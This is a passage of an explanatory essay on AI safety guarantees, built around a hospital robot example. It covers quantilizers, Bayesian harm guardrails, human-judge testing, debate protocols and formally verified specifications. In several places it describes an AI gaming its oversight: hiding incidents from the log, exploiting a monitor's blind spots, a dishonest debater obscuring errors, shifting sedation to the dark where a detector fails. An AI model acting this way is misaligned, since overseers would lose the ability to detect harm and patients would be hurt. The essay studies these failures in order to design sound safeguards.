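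As evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts, Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from only a few examples, which suggests that they already have most of each concept. Researchers have also found structures inside neural networks that seem to represent human concepts. Different networks can often be merged successfully, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks develop similar internal representations.

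These findings make it more plausible that an AI would have some counterpart to "tree" or "temperature". They are weaker evidence about a very different kind of AI, because babies have human brains and today's networks learn largely from material that people produced. The findings also don't test whether "harm" or "human values" satisfies mediation and redundancy. A language model can use the word "harm" much as we do in ordinary conversation even if its concept differs from ours in cases that people rarely discuss.

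## Guarantees that do not require a definition

QACI and natural latents both specify a concept indirectly. We can also leave the concept undefined and prove a bound that holds whatever it means. In the earlier example, a robot that never leaves a patient worse off in any respect never harms her under any definition of harm. Few useful robots could meet that standard. The guarantees below allow more useful behaviour, but instead of a definition they need a distribution of trusted actions, a prior over theories, a sample of tests or a human judge.

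### Quantilizers

A robot that maximizes a flawed utility function will look for whatever action the function overrates most. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a less extreme rule, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). We start from a distribution γ of actions that we trust, such as the actions a nurse might take, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The robot, called a *q*-quantilizer, ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what a nurse might do.

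Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of action *a*, which can be any function that is never negative. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes *a*. It keeps only the top fraction *q* of γ and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. Therefore

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected cost is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if a nurse were in charge. If nurses do something disastrous in one decision in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one in ten thousand. This is true even if every disastrous action is in the top 1%.

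The proof assumes only that *c* is never negative, so nobody has to define a disaster and the robot doesn't have to recognize one. In Cross and colleagues' example, the utility function has a narrow spike at the worst state. A powerful maximizer finds the spike, but a quantilizer reaches that state at most 1/*q* times as often as a nurse would.

The bound also holds for both nurses who disagree about morphine, though it may not help them. Suppose nurses give the disputed dose to 2% of dying patients. For the nurse who considers every such dose a harm, the trusted distribution has a 2% rate of harm, and multiplying this by 100 gives a bound of 200%. Quantilizers therefore protect us much better from things that nurses almost never do than from common practices that people disagree about.

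*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose a method makes some action *t* times as likely as it is under γ. If all the hidden cost belongs to that action, the method's expected hidden cost is *t* times that of a nurse. A method that always takes an action nurses take once in a million decisions could therefore have a million times a nurse's expected hidden cost. Blends of imitation and optimization have the same weakness if they end up choosing a single action.

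The requirement that *c* is never negative rules out hidden benefits. Suppose that in 99% of decisions nurses do some good worth 1 that the utility function omits, such as reassuring a frightened patient. In the other 1% they do something with a hidden cost of 99. Their average hidden cost is then zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer might choose only from the bad 1% and lose 99 every time. Carey's version of the bound covers hidden benefits up to a known limit, and with a limit of 1 it allows exactly this loss. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs are limited, only copying the nurses has any guarantee.

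Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to keep moving without falling. Quantilizers beat the systems that maximized the flawed reward in all three tasks. They also clearly beat simple imitation of human players in the hopping task, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Taylor's theorem applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, because no other task's hidden reward had an upper limit. Carey's quantilizers learned from recorded games, so they only approximated the ones in the theorem.

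### Quantilizing many decisions

Suppose a patient is harmed if and only if she gets a certain sedative at three visits in a row, and a nurse would give it with probability 1% at each visit, independently. With the nurse, the risk of harm over three visits is one in a million. If the sedative has the highest expected utility at each visit, a robot that quantilizes each decision with *q* = 0.01 always gives it, so harm is certain.

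In general, *T* separate decisions can multiply the risk by (1/*q*)ᵀ. *SPoRt* (2025) proves a bound of this form for a policy that never makes an action more than α times as likely as a base policy does. If the base policy violates a safety property with probability ε, the new policy violates it with probability at most εαᵀ. Even with α = 1.1, an ε of one in a million gives a bound of 1.4% after a hundred steps, so the bound is useful mainly for short tasks.

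The robot could instead choose a plan for the whole day from the best 1% of days that a nurse might have. The risk for the day is then at most 100 times a nurse's. However, the robot performs only as well as a nurse does on her best few days of the year.

MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on how we specify γ. On the ward, γ would probably come from a statistical model of nurses. If real nurses cause a disaster once in a million decisions, but decisions sampled from the model cause one once in ten thousand, the bound rises to 1%.

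### Bounding harm under uncertain theories

A quantilizer gives an action no extra scrutiny when there is evidence that the action is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. Harm is a variable *H* that is either 1 or 0, and developers don't have to specify when it is 1. The guardrail uses many theories, each giving a probability that *H* = 1 after a given action. Theories can differ about facts, such as what a drug does, and about what "harm" means. The guardrail updates the probability of each theory with Bayes' rule as data arrive.

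Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member. Listening only to the most pessimistic member would be safe but might block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

Suppose the guardrail has three theories about a new drug:

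| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| It sometimes causes falls | 25% | 2% | 0.005 |
| It often changes what patients want, which is a harm | 5% | 40% | 0.02 |

The average probability of harm is about 2.6%. If the third theory is true, this is far too low.

In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product, here the third, and uses its probability of harm, 40%. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm. Write *P* for the probability of a theory and *h* for the probability of harm it gives. With enough data, the true theory τ\* becomes the most probable one. The cautious theory τ̃ has the largest product, so

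*P*(τ̃) *h*(τ̃) ≥ *P*(τ\*) *h*(τ\*).

Since *P*(τ̃) is no larger than *P*(τ\*), *h*(τ̃) must be at least *h*(τ\*). The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a hospital wouldn't know when it could start relying on the guardrail.

On a real ward, patients change and the robot's own actions affect what it observes, so the observations aren't independent. The general theorem relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, updating never lowers the probability of the true theory below δ times its prior. To explain this, Bengio and colleagues compare one divided by that probability to a share price that never rises on average. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20.

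The guardrail now keeps every theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α < δ*P*₀(τ\*), where *P*₀ is the prior and τ\* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept. When it is kept, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any kept theory.

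Suppose we want δ = 0.05 and the true theory had a prior of 0.3. Then α must be below 0.015. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps all three theories, and the bound is 40%. With α = 0.1, it drops the third theory and the figure falls to 2%, but the theorem no longer applies.

### The truth must be among the theories

If the true theory has a prior of zero, neither theorem applies. Suppose the drug is dangerous with grapefruit juice and no theory on the list allows for this. With independent observations, the guardrail will converge to whichever theories best predict the data, and these may be completely wrong about the harm.

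A small prior on the true theory causes a different problem. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ = 0.05, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would then keep a vast number of absurd theories, some of which would predict harm from almost anything. Also, nobody knows the true theory's prior in advance, so choosing α requires a guess.

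Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an imaginary machine with ten levers. The agent's rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and the machine exploded if any reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very few actions and the machine often exploded. All 1,024 strings had equal priors, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024. Intermediate values of α worked about as well as averaging over the theories.

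The requirement of a true theory is harder to interpret when the theories disagree about values. Suppose one nurse's theory counts giving morphine as a harm and another's counts withholding it as a harm, but both predict the same observations. The easier theorem excludes this case by assuming that no two theories make identical predictions, but the general theorem allows it. Data cannot favour either theory, so the guardrail keeps both if α is small enough, and it may then block both actions. That would leave the patient in pain, whereas the experiment ended the episode whenever the guardrail had blocked every action.

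For a borderline case such as an hour of mild nausea, there may be no true theory. The guardrail could keep every reasonable definition, as in supervaluation, but then we would have to decide which definitions to include.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss how the guardrail learns about harm. Suppose it learns from the ward's incident log. Under one theory, *H* is 1 when a patient comes to harm, and under another, *H* is 1 when the log records a harm. The two theories agree as long as the log is accurate. If the robot finds a way to keep an incident out of the log, the data will fit the second theory better, even though that theory ignores unrecorded harms. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably still have both theories on its list before the first such incident. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the tampering.

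Several practical problems remain open. Developers need a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They also need to estimate the probabilities with a neural network. The network will make errors, and a capable agent might learn to find actions that it wrongly rates as safe.

### Testing with a human judge

We can also ask a person to judge each case. Suppose a doctor reviews 3,000 randomly chosen decisions by the robot and finds no harm in any of them. If each decision had an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% whenever *p* is above 0.1%, so we can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 0.1%. More generally, *n* trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/*n*. The 95% confidence means that this method would give a false bound at most one time in twenty.

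A doctor can judge whether a decision is harmful without defining harm. Tests that use her judgments can bound the probability that she would call a decision harmful, but her judgments may be wrong, and the tests may differ from real use.

| Departure from an ideal test | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The doctor misses half of all harms, at random | 0.2% |
| She misses nine out of ten | 1% |
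| Some situations are up to five times as common in real use as in the tests | 0.5% |
| 1% of situations in real use are of a kind the tests left out | 1.1% |
| The 3,000 trials are 30 copies each of 100 cases | 3% |

The fourth row uses the same inequality as the quantilizer, since no situation becomes more than five times as likely.

The doctor's random mistakes are fairly easy to allow for if we know how often she makes them. Measuring that rate requires testing her on cases whose correct verdict is already known, and nobody knows the correct verdict in disputed cases. Systematic mistakes are worse, because having her review more cases does not reveal them. If she never notices harms that appear a week later, 3,000 clean reviews provide no bound on how often those harms occur.

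The reviewer may also see harm where there is none. If she raises three false alarms in 3,000 reviews and we can't show that they are false, the bound rises to about 0.26%.

We could use a panel of doctors and count a decision as a failure if any of them objects. A result with no objections would give a bound for each doctor's idea of harm at once. This works well for a robot that delivers meals, but if the robot handles morphine, at least one doctor will object, so we won't get a result with no failures.

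Developers can also undermine the test by how they use it. Suppose they try 20 versions of the robot, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, and release one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. Training on the doctor's verdicts also weakens the test, because the robot learns to avoid the harms she notices. Most of the remaining harms will be ones she misses, so her error rate from before training no longer applies.

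### Debate

A doctor can't judge a treatment plan based on thousands of calculations she can't follow. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should debate the answer to a hard question in front of a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the main theorem of that proposal. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can check only short arguments can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an enormous number of steps.

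The debaters repeatedly halve their disagreement. Suppose debater A claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps. A states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and B chooses the half that it thinks contains a mistake. They do the same with that half. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If A's claim is false, at least one half contains a mistake in every round, so B can win by always choosing a half that does. If the claim is true, A can win by telling the truth.

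B may need unlimited computing power to find the right half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocols remove this requirement. A writes out the entire argument, B points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

These protocols treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Nobody has to define what makes its answers right, so the questions can contain vague words. The answers can also vary from person to person. In one example, A reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because of a flaw in its methods. A must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If B disputes this estimate, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who agree it is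 flawed is close enough to 75%.

The main theorem for this setting assumes that if the probability of each rater's answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most *K*ε. Under this assumption, if the honest side plays well, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates would raise the probability of accepting a true claim to about 98%.

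The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Still, with the constants in the published protocol, *K* = 1 requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof is meant to show how the number grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version of the theorem they checked in Lean.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

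Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work, and for some questions no argument exists that a person could check from start to finish. The halving method avoids this, but it lets a dishonest debater hide a mistake. Suppose debater A falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to factor the number, which neither can do, so B has to guess.

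*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error.

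In the example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten in the same way, his error in the next round is about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from hiding the mistake.

The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim earns at least a certain reward, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without using vastly more computation than she does. The proof constructs this Bob with a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that training finds a Bob who is good enough.

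The first part also requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. A proof in which all 20 steps must be correct has ρ = 20. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she may lose, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

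For training, the theorem implies that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if the debaters reach an equilibrium and the conditions fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* measures how many times the argument is split. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and ε = 0.01, Alice is right more than 95% of the time if the conditions fail on no more than one question in 25,600.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof. MIRI has warned that published proofs sometimes contain mistakes, and this error shows that the warning applies to proofs about AI safety too.

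### Debating a question of value

All these theorems define the correct answer as the one that follows from the judge's verdicts. If the question is whether a heavily sedated patient is doing well, and the judge always mistakes sedation for rest, the "correct" answer is yes, and the debater defined as honest would have to argue for it. A good debater might persuade a real judge to reconsider, which is one of the main attractions of debate, but the theorems don't account for this because they treat the judge's answers as fixed.

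Rare mistakes can also matter, because the debaters decide which question the judge sees. If a judge is wrong about one kind of question in a thousand, a dishonest debater can try to build an argument that depends on a question of that kind. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions, and the 2025 paper still lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

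Disagreement between judges is a separate problem, because the 2023 theorem applies only when a full check of the argument would lead to "yes" more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. If half of all nurses would approve the morphine and the conclusion depends on their approval, the theorem does not apply. Using a single judge would give us only her opinion.

Experiments don't yet fill this gap. The July 2026 version of the 2025 paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024, most of which used language models as both debaters and judges. It reports "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. Measuring that accuracy requires an answer key, which a dispute about morphine doesn't have. The paper leaves training language models with ideas from its protocol to later experiments.

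### What each guarantee leaves to trust

The four methods treat unforeseen cases differently. One such case is a new drug that permanently changes what a patient wants, when speakers have never settled whether such a change is a harm.

| Method | What we trust in place of a definition | What happens with the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The distribution of nurses' actions | The robot rarely gives it if nurses rarely would |
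| Bayesian guardrail | The prior over theories | The guardrail blocks it if a plausible theory predicts harm |
| Testing | The sample and the doctor | The bound covers it only if the tests included it and the doctor noticed the change |
| Debate | The judge | The judge's own verdicts determine the answer |

Quantilizers have an advantage here because they don't require a judgment about the drug. A quantilizer is unlikely to take an unusual action, whether it is good or bad, so it would also be slow to adopt a new drug that was much better than the old one.

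We often need one of these kinds of trust to justify another. The quantilizer's bound of one in 10,000 depends on nurses causing a disaster in at most one decision in a million. To establish this with 95% confidence, someone would have to review about three million of their decisions and find no disasters. If the reviewers miss half the disasters, the nurses' rate could be two in a million, and the bound becomes one in 5,000.

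## Proving that an AI system meets its specification

Some researchers still prefer to write a specification and prove that a system meets it. In the "Guaranteed Safe AI" framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a specification is a function ψ that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model. For the robot with the dose limit, ψ could be the probability that no patient swallows more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours. A verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system passes if it falls in a permitted range, such as 0.9999 to 1. Ideally, collective deliberation should determine the permitted risk.

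The upper limit of 1 is meant to stop the pressure to optimize once a system has fully satisfied its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be satisfied completely because a robot with an unlimited reward function can always gain by increasing its proxy further, even when doing so no longer serves the intended goal (Goodhart's law).

### Eight levels of specification

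The framework ranks ways of writing a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the ward.

| Level | Kind of specification | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The hospital switches it on and hopes |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuition | Doctors watch the robot and rate it |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model checks each plan against "do not harm patients" |
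| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No patient gets more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours |
| 4 | Logic that uses learned components for human concepts | No sedative for a patient whom a neural network classifies as refusing it |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | An AI drafts a rulebook for the ward, and staff check every clause |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full definition of harm, applied to everything the robot does |
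| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | The rules also settle the nurses' dispute about morphine |

The robot's dose limit is at level 3, and proving it took a few lines. The definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues is an attempt at level 6. Dalrymple and colleagues call a definition of this kind an appealing starting point, but say that using it in a detailed world model would be very challenging. The specification in their household robot example lists tasks such as cleaning and fetching, and adds that no harm should come to humans. A verifier can't check that last requirement until somebody formalizes it.

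### Learned concepts inside a logical rule

Level 4 is a compromise for concepts that people can recognize but can't define. Suppose the ward's rule is that the robot never sedates a patient who is refusing sedation. In logic, for every patient *p* and time *t*,

Sedates(*p*, *t*) → not Refuses(*p*, *t*).

Nobody can list all the words and gestures that count as refusing a sedative, so a neural network learns to recognize refusals from videos that nurses have labeled. A verifier might then prove that a robot never gives the sedative while the network's output is "refusing".

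This theorem is about the network's output. To draw a conclusion about patients, we need to allow for the network's mistakes. If every learned component is right throughout the robot's shift, the written rule and the intended rule agree about everything that happens. Therefore

P(breaks the intended rule) ≤ P(breaks the written rule) + Σ P(component *i* makes a mistake).

A proof can reduce the first term on the right to zero, if the rest of the world model is accurate. The other terms have to come from testing.

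Suppose 2% of the patients whom the robot approaches refuse, and the network misses one refusal in a thousand. The robot then sedates someone against her will in one approach out of 50,000. But suppose the network misses one refusal in four when the room is dark. A robot that gets more reward for calm patients may learn that its night rounds earn more, and leave all its sedation until then. If it does, the rate of sedation against a patient's will rises to one in 200 approaches, although the proof is still valid. The error rate that matters is the one in the situations the robot brings about, which may be very different from those in the test videos. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimization.

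The hospital could add a clause that forbids sedation in the dark. It could also replace the network with one that recognizes clear consent, and allow sedation only when the network detects it. A patient who silently turns her head away is a borderline case of refusing, but she isn't clearly consenting, so the robot wouldn't sedate her. As with the cautious bounds on harm, we no longer need the right answer in borderline cases, but the robot does less.

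Level 4 has an advantage over asking a language model whether a plan is harmful, because staff can read and argue about the logical part and test the network on one narrow question. But the nurses who labeled the videos decided what counts as refusing, and their decisions don't appear in the formula, so an auditor who reads only the logic will miss most of the value judgments.

Engineers can sometimes avoid defining learned concepts by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but a collision between a car and a person is fairly easy to define. The same approach works for a patient who falls out of bed, but not for refusal, because there the concept we can't define is part of the outcome we care about.

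### Narrower targets

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) recommends starting with requirements that are easy to state. Before anyone formalizes "don't drive humanity extinct", engineers could prove that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The paper also proposes hardware that checks a proof before it acts. A chip would not run a program, and a drone would not fly, unless the request came with a proof that it met a written standard. It wouldn't matter if a hostile AI had written the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a 300-line program can do the checking.

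In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a demonstration with a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted what the network had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It also has an undisputed specification, since everyone agrees on what addition is.

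DNA synthesizers illustrate how much a proof's usefulness depends on the choice of target. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification can include a list of forbidden sequences and an exact rule for what counts as a match, so the machine can determine whether any order is forbidden. People still have to choose the list, and the proof doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on it.

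Both papers also describe far more ambitious guarantees. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario of a bioterrorist attack, design software would produce only molecules provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a system that verifies that the risk of a sequence being used harmfully stays below some bound. These guarantees need more than a list of pathogens. The specification has to define harm, and the world model has to cover human biology.

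Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they considered writing the code and finding the proof the two really hard steps. This seems right for computer logins. But they also mention a top-level rule that would govern all other rules and might encode basic human values, and writing that specification would be by far the hardest part.

### How ARIA's programme changed

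The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which builds tools for this kind of proof. Its original aims, set out in a thesis in early 2024, were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

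*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's new thesis, explains why this changed. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA took £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models and spent it on tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where some evidence already suggests that proofs help. In a US military research programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The main obstacle was that proofs scaled poorly with system size. Ammann expects AI to change this.

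Cybersecurity also has much clearer specifications than most of medicine. A hospital can state exactly who may send commands to its robot, and a proof that nobody else can would be very useful, but it would not prevent the robot from giving the wrong drug on an authorized doctor's orders. The new thesis still allows for specifications about harm, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This is close to the definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, with doing nothing as the default action, and someone would have to choose the utilities here too.

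If AI agents write most of the proofs and a small program checks them, people no longer have to trust whoever wrote the proof. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore concerns how people write and check specifications. Ammann wants elicitation tools that help people state their goals, including when the knowledge is spread across several people or nobody has put it into words. She also wants auditing tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These are research aims, and the thesis reports no results for them.

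### Translating and auditing specifications

Most people on the ward can't write formal logic, so a machine would have to translate what they say. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train a translator on mathematics. One AI model turns informal statements into formal ones, and another tries to prove the formal versions. If the second model succeeds, and the formal statement is as useful for proving other things as the original was, the two statements count as a correct translation and become training data.

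This is a reasonable test for mathematics, where a mistranslated theorem is often false or useless. It is much weaker for safety rules. Suppose a doctor writes, "No patient may have more than 4 grams of paracetamol in a day", and the translator takes "day" to mean a calendar day. A robot following the translated rule may give 4 grams at 11 p.m. and another 4 grams at 1 a.m. The translation is valid formal text, and a prover can easily show that a controller satisfies it. Rules that are too weak are usually easier to satisfy, so a successful proof is weak evidence that the translation is faithful.

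Translating the formula back into English may not help either, because the result could be "no patient may have more than 4 grams in a day", which looks perfect.

A better check is to test the specification on cases with known answers. One of the 2026 studies of AI-written specifications did this with code that violated the original requirements, and the specifications exposed the violation in only about a quarter of attempts. We could test a translated definition of harm the same way, on cases everyone agrees about. It should count a fatal overdose as a harm and a glass of water as harmless.

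Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also search for cases where two candidate specifications differ. Given both readings of "day", the search would find the doses at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., and the doctor could immediately say that she didn't mean to allow them. Nobody needs to have the correct specification in advance. The method fails if both candidates leave out the same thing. For example, if neither mentions liver disease, both will allow 4 grams for a patient with a damaged liver.

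Applied to harm, a search like this would soon find the morphine dispute and the drug that changes what a patient wants. The hospital can learn from an audit that it has a decision to make, but it can't learn an answer that everyone already had in mind.

Ammann's programme therefore includes research on how groups should make such decisions. One idea is to use bargaining solutions from economics. The best-known, from John Nash, chooses the option with the largest product of everyone's gains, each measured against what that person would get if the group couldn't agree. Suppose the dying patient has to wait for a doctor if the nurses can't agree, and both nurses rate that outcome at 2.

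| Option | First nurse's rating | Second nurse's rating | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 10 | 0 | Ruled out, since the second nurse would lose |
| Half dose | 7 | 6 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Quarter dose | 4 | 8 | 2 × 6 = 12 |

Nash's rule chooses the half dose. Unlike adding up utilities, it doesn't require us to compare how strongly the two nurses feel. If we multiply all of the second nurse's ratings by ten, every product grows tenfold and the half dose still wins. But the answer depends on what happens if the nurses don't agree. If the patient would then get no morphine, and the second nurse rates that at 9, she has no reason to accept any of these options. A hospital can use this method to settle on a specification, but it first has to choose a fair outcome for when the nurses don't agree.

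### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Software engineer Andrew Dickson thinks the world model is an even greater obstacle. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he points out that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the code wouldn't make the software fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

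Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, we would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. We would also need detailed initial measurements of the body. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson doubts that human-level AI would change this quickly, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on the same problems.

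A reader of Dickson's post objected that he had attacked the most ambitious proposals and overlooked the modest ones, such as a synthesizer that can't make listed pathogens. The objection is fair for listed pathogens, but Dickson was also answering proposals that the two papers do make, and his argument against proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless seems very strong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes the same criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving DNA harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

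One of Dalrymple and colleagues' answers to the general worry about world models is that a model can specify a set of things a person might do, without predicting which will happen, and the verifier then checks all of them. Suppose visitors might secretly give a patient up to 1.5 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours. If the robot limits itself to 2.5 grams, the total provably stays within 4 grams. The drawback is that patients without such visitors get less pain relief, and if visitors might bring any amount, no limit on the robot is enough.

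They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for verification. This doesn't quite follow, because a hostile AI only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier needs one good enough to rule out every action that could do serious damage.

Another answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because we still have to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time working directly through what could go wrong. Assumptions such as "visitors bring at most 1.5 grams" are worth making explicit because ward staff can check them, but a model of the whole economy would contain too many assumptions for anyone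 to check.

Critics and defenders come closest to agreeing about software that has to resist attack. A programmer can prove that no input will make a program reveal a password, because the proof only has to cover the program. Proving that the program never damages anything else is much harder. The program might send a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the code of every system that the program could reach.

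Dickson's last objection is that even a correct proof may not apply to the machine in use. A hospital that buys a robot with a certificate can't easily tell whether the robot's circuits match the ones in the proof, and a user who talks to a chatbot over the internet can tell even less. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys so that it can no longer be authenticated as the certified machine.

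### Large models and biased people

*Formal Verification is Overrated* also argues that the models themselves are too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than today's tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's arithmetic as exact would simplify the proof, but rounding can change what a model does.

The framework can avoid this problem because it doesn't require anyone to verify the model's parameters. An untrusted model can propose an action, and a small trusted program can block the action unless it meets the specification. The dose controller works this way, no matter how strange the model that writes the prescriptions is. For a rule about refusal, though, the trusted program would need its own way to recognize a refusal, so it would again rely on a learned component that makes mistakes.

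Theorists and engineers have disagreed about how far proofs can go beyond such simple checks. One view is that any plan to prove corrigibility for a system like MuZero is doomed. (MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games without knowing the rules in advance.) Proofs about very large models are far beyond the state of the art, and realistic assumptions about biased humans are very hard to formalize. Proofs about simpler systems may not carry over to large ones with complex behaviour.

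The theorists reply that they want a general theory, not theorems about one particular network and its training data. The theory would start from broad assumptions, such as that computation is limited and people are approximately rational, and they think it could be useful without a detailed model of human bias. With such a theory, developers could design systems that are easier to prove things about, and check by experiment whether the assumptions hold.

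Both sides accept that a theory is only as good as its assumptions and that theorems about advanced AI would be valuable. They disagree mostly about how much the theorems could cover. Given Skalse and Abate's result about slightly wrong discount factors, a theorem about "approximately rational" people would have to specify which departures from rationality it tolerates and show that they do little damage.

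### Should the specification mention people at all?

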